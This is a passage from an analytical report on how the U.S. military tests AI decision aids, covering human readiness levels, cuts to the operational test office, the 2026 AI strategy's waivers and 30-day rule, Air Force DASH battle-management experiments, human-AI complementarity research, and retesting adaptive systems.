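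| 6 | The mature design works for people in a realistic simulation or the real setting | A prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Representative users have tested the design in an operational environment | A prototype works in an operational environment |
| 8 | Representative users have tested the completed system in mission operations, and the program has approved it | The completed system has passed its tests |
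| 9 | Units use the system successfully while the program monitors human performance | The system works in actual missions |

For the targeting aid, the requirement that soldiers reject 90 percent of wrong boxes within ten seconds belongs at level 3. An IMPRINT model of the crew's workload would come at level 4 and trials with recorded drone video at level 5. The night exercise with an ordinary headquarters unit belongs at level 7 or 8, depending on whether the aid is finished.

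The two scales should advance together. The U.S. Department of Defense warns that a mismatch endangers cost, schedule and performance as well as the users. Suppose the software is at technology level 7 and flies on real drones, but the program has only written its human performance requirements, which puts it at human level 3. The program still has to do modeling, part-task tests and simulations, and any of these might show that the display needs rebuilding after the developers have built everything around it. Managers can anticipate this risk if they see both levels, but may schedule fielding too soon if they see only the technology level.

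AI makes such a gap more likely. A commercial language model may have millions of users and look mature, but its human readiness level for targeting might be 2 or 3 if nobody has worked out what a targeting officer needs from it or how often that officer would notice its mistakes.

Human readiness can also advance faster than the technology. Designers can test a display early by having a hidden colleague draw the boxes in place of the model, which costs little and exposes bad buttons. But the colleague's mistakes will differ from the trained model's. Designers can therefore learn a lot about the screen layout but very little about whether soldiers will catch the model's errors, so the program has to test that again with the real model.

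The Department of Defense announced its adoption of the standard on August 1, 2025. The announcement says programs can apply the scale within their existing engineering and HSI work, but it does not order them to. The Army was already using the scale. Pamela Savage-Knepshield, who leads HSI for the Army's fire support software, has aligned her design process with its levels. She aims to find the gaps between soldier and system early, so that soldiers have less to memorize.

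### What the 2025 defense act requires

Accounts of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025 disagree on whether it requires programs to use the scale. The Senate bill of July 2024 did not require them to. Section 244 required the Secretary of Defense to start reviewing the standard within 90 days and determine whether any of it "can and should" be added to the department's procedures. As part of the review, the secretary had to make a preliminary map of the department's human readiness levels and show how they corresponded to the technology levels of major programs. A briefing to the armed services committees was due within 180 days.

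The final act requires about as much. HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025) describes a review of the standard and a report on the readiness levels of all major development and acquisition programs. Somebody has to assess each major program to report its level, which may be why some readers came to think the law made the scale compulsory. But a program could report a level of 2 and still proceed. Smaller programs, probably including the targeting aid, would not have to report anything.

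The society had lobbied for the provision for years and publishes the standard, so it has reason to present the act as a major win. Even so, the review and the department's later adoption of the standard gave HSI specialists a number they can show a program manager.

The number mainly records which work a program has completed, not how well people perform with the system. Two targeting aids could both reach level 8 after proper tests with representative soldiers, even if the soldiers caught 95 percent of the wrong boxes with one aid and 60 percent with the other, as long as the program office accepted both results. An analyst therefore can't derive a human error probability from the level. Technology readiness levels have the same limit, since a radio can reach level 9 and still be a poor radio. Programs can address this by reporting the measured rate next to the level and stating in advance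 what rate level 8 requires.

The levels are also ranks rather than quantities. A step from 3 to 4 may take a month and a step from 6 to 7 two years, so a program at level 6 is not two-thirds of the way to 9. Retraining also complicates the rating, because it can change the model's errors while the display, the manual and the crew stay the same. A cautious program at level 8 would repeat at least the tests that depend on those errors before keeping its rating.

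Level 9 is the most demanding for AI because it requires systematic monitoring of how people perform once the system is in service. That monitoring would require a log of outputs and decisions, which some systems may not keep.

### The test office and its reduction

Independent testers can provide something a readiness level doesn't, which is a result with real users that the program office did not produce. In the best-known recent example, DOT&E found that an infantry company did better with its old equipment than with IVAS. In its annual report for fiscal year 2024, the office reported a similar problem with the XM157, a computerized rifle sight that measures the range and calculates where to aim. Soldiers rated its usability as below average or failing. Neither product is mainly an AI system, but an AI-enabled successor could have the same problems, most of which involved things like weight,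 comfort and controls.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant, nonessential functions that were not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs adequately.

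The argument that DOT&E is redundant has some merit. Each service has its own test organization, which plans and runs most operational tests, while DOT&E reviews the plans, observes the tests and reports on them. In the IVAS test, Army soldiers did the shooting, and DOT&E's presence did not affect how many targets they hit. But the Army was also buying the system, and DOT&E, as an office outside the service, had to approve the test plan beforehand and could publish the result afterwards. Both tasks become harder with fewer staff.

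The savings suggest that the office lost more capacity than the 48 job cuts indicate. Those cuts alone could not save $300 million, which would be more than $6 million a job, so most of the money must have been going to contractors and other outside support. Much of the office's technical analysis depended on that support. A shortage of analysts may affect human performance tests more than others, because it is easier to determine whether a missile hit its target than to reconcile a survey, a log and forty interviews, which takes weeks.

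Hegseth left the office's legal duties in place, and a major weapon program still cannot go into full production before it completes operational testing. But this rule may not cover the targeting aid, because programs on the software pathway do not normally count as major programs under the law.

### The Barrier Removal Board and the 30-day rule

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 applies similar reasoning to AI, stating that "Speed wins" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute that slows the delivery of AI. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with data sharing, contracting,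 hiring, and permission to run software on military networks.

The board can waive only requirements that are not set by statute. Nearly all the rules on how programs test with users are department policy, including Instruction 5000.95, the operational testing manual and the readiness standard, so the board could presumably waive any of them for an AI project. It could not waive the 2019 statute on coordinating HSI or the law on operational testing of major programs.

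Congress has since added some law on AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense act for 2026. Many speed up adoption, while others require the department to write standards and frameworks. One creates a steering committee of senior officials whose duties include setting policy on the evaluation of AI. The board can't abolish that committee, but it might be able to waive the committee's policies, since those would not be statutes.

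The strategy's 30-day rule directs CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest commercial models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". On a narrow reading, the rule applies only to vendors. A company that needs six months to get a new model onto military networks should lose to one that needs three weeks, but the department could still take longer to decide whether to use the model. Kane and Chaudhry read the rule more broadly, as an order to adopt new models within 30 days. They add that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, requires deployment within about a month, so the narrow reading may no longer matter much.

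Hegseth argued for speed in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying that barriers in testing and contracting are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". There is a good argument for this view. If a vendor releases a new model every two months and a test takes six, the testers finish with the first version on the day the fourth comes out. Their report then describes software that no unit should still be running. Delay also harms soldiers who have to use a worse version in the meantime, and accident reports won't attribute that harm to testing.

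Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers should have been removed sooner and that the old practice of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely does not suit models that change constantly. They object that the Pentagon has built little in its place. On May 1 the Pentagon went from one to eight vendors of advanced models on its most highly classified networks, without a matching increase in evaluators, lawyers or test facilities. The June memorandum named assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or money to it.

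They also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators will discover the failures themselves, stop trusting the model and work around it. This fits the evidence that one visible mistake can put people off a good system. Their figures on how often models invent facts are weaker support, because the 2025 benchmark behind them tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

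The strategy's monthly reporting requirement may matter as much as the waivers. Every month, CDAO has to report how fast the department's leading AI projects deploy and how long their development cycles take. Holland & Knight's summary mentions no monthly figure for how many of a model's errors its users catch. Officials who see only the speed figures will naturally try to improve those.

### How much testing fits into a month

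For a simple system, testers can learn a good deal in 30 days. At ten seconds a box, a soldier can review 200 boxes in about 33 minutes. If the testers make a quarter of the boxes wrong, that soldier sees 50 errors, and ten soldiers see 500 in a morning. That would easily show whether soldiers who caught 60 percent of the old version's errors catch only 20 percent of the new version's.

Measuring a Patriot crew's catch rate precisely, however, would take 8,600 hours of simulation, enough to keep 12 simulators running day and night for the whole month. The program would have to accept a rougher figure, rely on earlier versions or wait.

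The value of a short delay depends on how likely the new version is to make the team worse. Suppose a unit reviews 1,000 boxes a day. With the old version, 100 are wrong and the soldiers catch 60, so 40 errors get through. The new version makes only 60 errors a day. If the soldiers catch 40 of them, 20 get through and the unit is much better off. But if the remaining errors are subtle and the soldiers catch only 12 of them, 48 get through and the team is slightly less accurate than it was with the old version.

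If the new version is good, each day of testing costs the unit 20 errors that it could have avoided. If it is bad and stays in use for 180 days before anyone notices, fielding it adds 8 errors a day, or 1,440 in all. Assuming that the test gives the right answer, it is worth running when the chance of a bad version is higher than:

break-even chance = cost of delay / (cost of delay + harm avoided)

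The delay from a ten-day test leads to 200 errors, so the test is worth running if the chance of a bad version is above about 12 percent. A 90-day test leads to 1,800 errors and is worth running only if that chance is above 56 percent. With these numbers, Hegseth would be right to refuse the 90-day test but wrong to waive the ten-day one. A version that could do much more damage would justify a longer wait.

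The ten days are realistic only if the program already has labeled pictures that the model's developers have not seen, ordinary crews who are available at short notice, and software that records every answer. Assembling these from nothing could take longer than the month. British rules require project teams to involve users in testing after retraining, which gives a manager a reason to keep such a test ready. In the American system, the manager has to find the money for it while reporting to people who track the schedule closely.

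A short test will also miss automation bias that builds up over weeks. To detect it, the program would have to keep planting errors in exercises or checking the soldiers' decisions in service for months after the new version arrived.

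## Comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together

Suppose a test shows that soldiers identify 80 percent of vehicles correctly by themselves and 83 percent with a targeting aid. The program manager can report an improvement, but if the aid alone gets 85 percent right, the soldiers are making its answers worse. A test that only compares soldiers with and without the aid can't reveal this. Testers need to measure people alone, the AI alone, and the two together, all with the same pictures, time limit and scoring.

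Complementarity is how much better the team does than the better of its two members:

complementarity = team's score − higher of the two solo scores

In this example it is 83 − 85, or −2 points. The team scores three points higher than the soldier alone but two points lower than the machine alone.

A negative score does not always justify removing the soldier. The score counts every mistake equally, as the unweighted team error formula does, and a commander may also want a person to answer for each decision. But the manager should know how much the soldier's check lowers performance.

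### How a team can beat both its members

On 100 pictures, the soldier makes 20 mistakes and the aid makes 15. If the aid's 15 mistakes are all on pictures that the soldier also gets wrong, choosing between their answers can give at most 85 correct. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about three pictures, and choosing perfectly between their answers would give about 97 correct.

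Suppose the mistakes are unrelated and each picture has two possible answers, friendly or hostile. The soldier and the aid are both right on 68 pictures. The aid alone is right on 17 and the soldier alone on 12, so they disagree on 29. A soldier who always accepted the aid's answer would score 85. The team that scored 83 settled only 15 of the 29 disagreements correctly, about as many as by tossing a coin, and needed 18 to beat the aid.

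Complementarity therefore depends on whether the soldier and the AI make different mistakes and whether the soldier can tell which answer to trust. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models these two factors mathematically, as the correlation between the two sets of errors and how well each member's confidence tracks its accuracy. A team can also do better than choosing between its members' initial answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that when there are more than two possible answers, the team may settle on one that neither member proposed at first.

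*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested the part about confidence. Its participants worked with AIs that were each right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by AUC, the chance that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, the confidence score does no better than chance. Each 0.1 increase in AUC was associated with about two more percentage points of complementarity. The developers of the targeting aid might therefore improve the team's performance without making the aid more accurate, although the confidence labels in Tatasciore's experiment did not improve results overall.

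### The DASH experiments of 2025

The Air Force has come closest to making this comparison with military crews, in a series of events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At each event, software developers spend about two weeks with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from command posts. The developers build tools for one step of the crews' work, and the crews try them in simulated combat.

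The first event, in April 2025, focused on working out which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, are possible, permitted and desirable for something on the map. Four companies and an Air Force coding team took part. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then through similar ones with the new software. With the software, the teams decided seven times faster on average. The machines responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Because the crews worked without the software first, practice may explain a little of the gain, but it is unlikely to account for a sevenfold increase in speed.

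DASH 2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for each target. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley), an Air Force press release, reports that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews without software. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The machines were again about as accurate as people.

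Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more reserved. He told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options, while crews took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options were not viable. For instance, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. He thought two weeks was too little time to build in checks.

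Claude and the press release could both be right, because "on par" does not specify how good the crews' own options were. According to the release, one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. The figures for the number of options are harder to reconcile, since ten options is only about three times as many as three. Perhaps Claude was describing a typical problem and the release was giving a total.

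For DASH 3, in September 2025, six companies and the Air Force's own team built tools to generate complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Crews came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options met that standard. The organizers saw no hallucinations. They could not fully simulate weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, such as an airfield closure.

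Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, explained part of the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had deliberately given crews unfamiliar problems and an hour to solve them. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews could not rely on figures they knew, because the experiment used unclassified stand-ins for real data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people forgot under pressure. The company with the 97 percent tool had reworked every spreadsheet and converted the text into a form its software could use.

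Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, with an independent 97 percent chance of getting each one right, and nobody corrected its mistakes, about two-thirds of the plans would be free of errors.

### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions in a larger event called MASH. One tool suggested what to do about a target, the next matched a weapon to the target, and the third built the course of action. Each simulation used tools from different developers, connected by Air Force Research Laboratory software. The official account is again Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could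 now complete five or six in that time with the tool. He called the tool's options accurate but gave no measurement of their quality.

The battle managers at MASH also evaluated the software, with its developers sitting directly behind them. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the event, reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of the courses of action in the second week. This setup was useful for improving the tools, but it made them hard to measure because the software and the crews were both changing during the test. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data analysis was still under way.

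The next DASH took place in July, and the Air Force reported on it in September. A Space Force member led a mixed crew, which worked both with and without the vendors' tools while the rules of engagement changed. A caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes researchers analyzing operator workload data. Frost says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that people in both services face the same mental challenges, and that a well-designed team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". The Air Force gave no workload scores, so a program can't use the result to decide how many people a command post needs.

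| Event | People alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline | Three times as many valid solutions, errors on par | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 16 minutes, 3 options | 8 seconds, 10 options, accuracy on par | No separate score released |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool | No separate score released |
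| MASH, May 2026 | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes (one officer's account) | No score released | Five or six in the same time (same officer) |
| DASH, July 2026 | No score released | No score released | Less mental load, no figures |

### Why the DASH figures don't settle the question

None of the five events has public quality scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, so nobody outside the Air Force can calculate complementarity. The Air Force probably has some of the data, because researchers recorded how crews with and without software performed when they competed in DASH 2. In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Frost predicted that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone, but that complementarity can't be tested with the released figures.

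The share of viable options may also be the wrong measure, because a commander carries out only one plan. If a crew produces three options for a problem, each with an independent 48 percent chance of being viable, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one will work. A machine that produces 300 options per problem (6,000 across 20 problems) at a 70 percent viability rate will almost certainly include a good one, along with about 90 bad ones. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. The outcome depends on which plan the crew picks and whether they improve it first.

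In DASH 3, the Air Force compared the best of several tools with typical crews. This is partly fair, since the Air Force would buy the best tool and staff its command posts with ordinary people. But the winner of a contest is usually a little lucky. If seven tools all had a true rate of 85 percent and judges scored 30 options from each, the top tool would score about 93 percent on average. Retesting the winner on new problems would remove this advantage and show whether the tool works when its developers haven't prepared the briefing by hand.

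The Air Force has not said who judged viability in DASH 3, or whether the judges knew which options came from software. Judges who knew might have been lenient with a colleague's plan, or impressed by a neatly formatted one. The public accounts also don't give the number of options behind the two percentages. If the crews produced 25 options and 12 passed, their true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 67 percent. Even so, a gap as wide as 97 to 48 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

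Smaller gaps need far more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each condition needs roughly:

number of decisions = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

In this formula, p is the average success rate and d is the difference between the two rates. Distinguishing a 65 percent success rate from an 85 percent one takes about 75 decisions per condition, which would be feasible in a DASH event. Distinguishing the team's 83 percent from the machine's 85 percent takes more than 5,000. Using the same problems in every condition reduces the number needed, but 20 problems would still be far too few.

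The machine scores are also more than a year old. Developers built the tools in about two weeks using 2025 models, and models have improved greatly since. A tool built now would probably make fewer mistakes, and weather data alone might have prevented some of the old ones, such as the one involving a weapon that couldn't see through cloud. The crews' scores were probably too low too, because the problems lay outside their training. Even allowing for both changes, we can't tell whether people and AI together would now outperform AI alone.

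### The evaluation harness

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness that could compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. An evaluation harness is software that gives any AI system the same tasks, records what it does and scores the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026), this one, requested under the name MYSTIC DEPOT, has to let experts assess workload, usability and mission performance in all three cases. Peck, a defense journalist, quotes the central requirement, to find out whether teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone".

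The harness also has to simulate poor network connections and automatically attack the AI with hostile prompts. It must run on secret and top secret networks, and the government wants to use it in many programs. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the companies have to supply methods for writing benchmarks that are hard to game, with clear scoring and baselines from openly available models. A baseline from an open model can show how much better a vendor's model is, but it can't replace the human-only condition, which requires recruiting crews.

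Companies had until March 24 to respond. As of early December, the government did not appear to have announced a winner, although it may have signed an agreement without publicizing it. In August Kane and Chaudhry were still asking whether the Pentagon could evaluate AI before deploying it.

Even a finished harness would make the AI-alone condition much easier to repeat than the other two. When a vendor releases a new model, the harness can test it alone overnight. The human-only scores from the previous test are still usable if the tasks haven't changed. But the human-AI team's score depends on how people respond to the new model, so crews have to come back for each release. A manager with 30 days will be tempted to test the model alone and assume that adding a person can only help.

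### What other experiments have found

The civilian evidence contradicts that assumption. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues call it "human augmentation" when the team beats the person, and "human-AI synergy", or positive complementarity, when the team beats both the person and the AI. On average, they found human augmentation but not synergy.

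The differences below are in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Teams of a person and an AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The team beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad.

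The results also depended on the kind of task. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the review found performance losses when teams made decisions and gains when they created content. Checking boxes on the targeting aid is a decision, while drafting a course of action seems closer to creating content. One DASH 3 participant described the software's output as 80 percent solutions that gave crews something to build on. Crews may therefore add more to a planning tool than to a targeting aid, though no one has compared the two in the same experiment.

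Most of those studies used older AI, and the ones from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect in either direction. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from October 2026, covers much more recent work. Across 1,955 results, teams beat people alone by 0.53, which puts the average team ahead of about 70 percent of people working alone. Only 171 of those results included a score for the AI alone. In these, teams fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. That interval includes the earlier estimate of −0.23, so the update is not evidence that teams have become worse, but it does suggest that better AI has not solved the problem. Better AI may even make these shortfalls more common, because the AI will more often be better than the person.

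The method may account for a small part of the shortfall. The team is compared with the higher of two measured scores, which tends to be inflated by chance. With 50 people in each condition and no real difference between the solo scores, this would lower the result by about 0.08, too little to explain a result of −0.35. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

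Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), one group of participants managed stock with advice from a conventional ordering algorithm, a language model did the same job, and another group of participants had help from both the algorithm and the model. The teams scored 0.534 on average, about 10 percent above the better solo score of 0.484. The statistical test allowed for differences between participants, but they all faced the same three sequences of demand, so the advantage might not hold for other sequences.

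### Kendall's case and Pfaff's case

These results give some support to people who think the operator should do less. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Obama and was Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, argued at a roundtable in July 2026 that machines can outperform human operators in some situations, and that the military should let them act when they do (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). He said the military must also have confidence in the system, test it and train people to use it.

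If the AI alone scores 85, the team scores 83 and all mistakes are equally serious, keeping the soldier involved means accepting two more errors in every 100 decisions, and some of those errors may kill people. The War Zone mentions an older test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. He may have been right, but testers would have to replay the flight in a simulator with the AI left on to find out. A service that never tests the AI alone will tend to assume the pilot was right.

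Anthony Pfaff of the U.S. Army War College doubts that a reliability score can settle such questions for most of what commanders do. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, such as whether an object is a tank, and mysteries, which may never have one, such as what the enemy intends. A plan can fail even if it was the best available, or succeed for bad reasons. For mysteries, Pfaff would judge whether the people, software and procedures together fit their surroundings. He divides fit into three parts: whether the system presents relevant information clearly, whether it produces plausible explanations, and whether it leads to timely decisions and corrects itself afterwards.

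Pfaff also repeats an argument that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. This is mainly a danger when conditions change, as with the targeting aid in snow.

Pfaff and Kendall disagree less than their slogans suggest, and mainly over plans and predictions. Pfaff expects machines eventually to handle most puzzles about where the enemy is and how strong it is, which is close to Kendall's position. For plans and predictions, "fit" has the same weakness as "easy to use", because a commander can declare that a system fits and no test can show otherwise. But even when a question has no checkable answer in one case, testers can collect statistics over many. Staffs could play 100 war games against a thinking opponent in each of the three conditions and count how often they achieve the commander's goal. If the opponent changes tactics halfway through,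 testers can also time how long the players in each condition take to notice, which would measure the last part of what Pfaff means by fit. The DASH judgments of viability mostly cover puzzles, such as fuel, range and routing.

For a given task, the useful evidence is the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, both in ordinary conditions and in conditions the developers did not prepare for. Suppose the enemy sets out decoys, and the targeting aid's score drops from 85 to 55 percent, the soldier's from 80 to 75, and the team's from 83 to 72.

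| Condition | Soldier alone | Aid alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| Decoys | 75% | 55% | 72% |

The team scores two points lower than the aid on ordinary pictures and 17 points higher on pictures with decoys. It therefore makes fewer errors overall if more than 2 / (2 + 17), or about 11 percent, of the pictures contain decoys. Below that share, Kendall's advice gives fewer errors. Above it, the unit should keep the soldier in the decision, though if more than half the pictures contain decoys, the soldier would do better with the aid switched off. A unit that could recognize the decoys would do best by letting the aid decide on ordinary pictures and the soldier decide on the rest. Testers would have to measure how often soldiers recognize decoys in time, since the aid will probably report the same confidence on both kinds of picture.

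## Testing systems that adapt to their users

Scores for the soldier, the aid and the team stay useful only while all three behave roughly as they did in the test. An adaptive system changes its behavior in service through learning, memory or updates. If it adjusts to a particular user or unit, it is also personalized, and different users get different behavior.

### How a test result goes out of date

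Suppose the developers give the targeting aid a memory. It records which boxes a soldier rejects and moves similar boxes down the list, so that the soldier sees the most likely targets first. In June, testers start the aid with an empty memory and report that soldiers using it decide correctly on 88 percent of pictures.

By September, a soldier in farming country has rejected several hundred of the aid's boxes around tractors, most of them next to barns. The aid now puts anything beside a barn at the bottom of the list. Nobody has released new software since June, so the version number hasn't changed and the paperwork doesn't require another test. If the enemy starts parking launchers beside barns, the soldier may never scroll down far enough to see them.

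The soldier's mental model is also out of date. In June, the software ranked the list by its confidence in each item. It now ranks the list by a mixture of its confidence and the soldier's own habits, although the screen looks the same.

Developers can change a system's behavior more suddenly with an update. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves toward users without a matching public disclosure. An unannounced change to a safety filter counts even if the underlying model stays the same. Users may not notice the problem. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one experiment in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and another in which a simple notice of the update helped repair trust after failures.

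When an aid adapts to each user, testers no longer have a single aid to test. A soldier in farmland and a soldier in a port town may start with identical software and, three months later, get different rankings for the same picture. Their average score may not describe either of them. If one goes on leave and the other takes over the workstation, the replacement will see a familiar screen but get rankings adapted to the other soldier.

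### Why armed forces want adaptation

Commanders already expect their staffs to adapt to them. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the Army, observes that the best staffs internalize their commander's style and specific needs over time. A new staff officer might bring five options with long appendices, and after a few weeks bring only the two that the commander would consider, with the fuel figures at the top. Planning software that never learned would keep producing options the commander would not consider.

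The Army also wants to keep what it learns from one mission to the next. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, propose command systems that adapt to battlefield dynamics across missions. They also describe the confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent before they act so that the commander can check they have understood. A personalized system could do something similar by listing what it has learned about its user, such as "rank vehicles beside barns last", and letting the user delete any mistakes.

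People may also trust a system more if it decides as they would. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, studied this for medical decisions in its In the Moment program. McVay's *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* reports that closer alignment between a person and the software predicted more trust and more delegation. But software can resemble its user without being accurate, and it may learn the user's mistakes.

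In the earlier example with unrelated mistakes, either the soldier or the aid was right on 97 of 100 pictures. Suppose the aid learns from the soldier's decisions and copies the soldier's mistakes on ten pictures that it used to get right. Its accuracy falls from 85 to 75 percent, and even if the soldier always chose correctly between the two answers, only 87 would now be right. But the soldier and the aid now disagree on 19 pictures instead of 29, so the soldier may well think that the aid has improved.

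### A review of 240 test practices

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods can handle systems that change like this. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 distinct test practices. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions about the system under test, and concluded that AI agents, such as those planned for Agent Network, weaken all eight.

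| What testers assume | How an AI agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behavior into groups and try a sample of each | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| They know what information the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources while it runs |
| The system's connections stay the same | An ally's system joins the network after the test |
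| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Two staffs enter the same problem and get different plans |
| A result stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behavior under the same version number |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent changes its priorities, and nobody can tell whether it reacted to new intelligence or misread the order |
| Parts that work separately will work together | Sound plans for supply, strikes and reconnaissance assume different timetables |
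| A person can supervise the system | Proposals arrive faster than an officer can review them |

To justify fielding a system, officials need a claim about how it will behave, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in service. Richard and colleagues argue that if the system changes, that argument no longer holds, even if the claim is clear and the test was excellent.

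Memory is their clearest example. They imagine an agent that maintains a map of ships for a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its observations and inferences without marking which is which. If it saw a boat moving slowly near a port and inferred that the boat was fishing, the next officer sees "fishing boat" and can't tell that no one saw a net. Wiping or freezing the memory would make the old test results apply again, but it would also remove the continuity the navy bought the agent for.

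One method is to keep a frozen copy of the version testers approved and regularly run a sample of real inputs through both the copy and the system in service. If a targeting aid and its frozen copy rank 2 percent of pictures differently in July and 15 percent in September, the aid's memory has clearly changed how it ranks them. Someone still has to find out which ranking is better. The comparison also can't show how the soldiers using the aid have changed, because the frozen copy has no user.

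Because some evidence can only come from service, Richard and colleagues argue that the decision to field a system should remain under review. Approval would carry expiry conditions, and a named owner would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. For the targeting aid, approval might lapse after 90 days, when the unit moves to new terrain, or when the aid and its frozen copy give different results on more than 10 percent of pictures. The owner would then have to order a new test, reset the memory or withdraw the aid. Medical regulation has a related model, in which a manufacturer gets advance approval for a limited range of changes. Setting the limits is hard, and Richard and colleagues list how much change should trigger a new test as a main unsolved problem.

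The paper names supervisability as an assumption and calls it the largest gap, but leaves it out of its assessment of possible remedies. Measuring supervisability requires experiments with human subjects, which are not among the test practices the paper collects. It also requires knowing how well the system currently performs, because otherwise nobody can judge whether an operator relies on it appropriately. The paper warns against using approval rates as a substitute. Officers approve more proposals when a system improves, but also when approving becomes a habit, so a higher rate alone doesn't show that the system is better.

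The review covers public documents, so it may miss classified programs that have already solved some of these problems. Its conclusions about agents come from reasoning about how they work, not from trials, and the researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. The point about memory depends little on these limitations, because it follows from rules that require retesting only after a declared change.

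### What a benchmark would measure

The evaluation harness the Pentagon requested would compare people, AI and teams. A benchmark for adaptive systems (a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring) would have to repeat these comparisons as the person and the system change, and it would need at least five measures.

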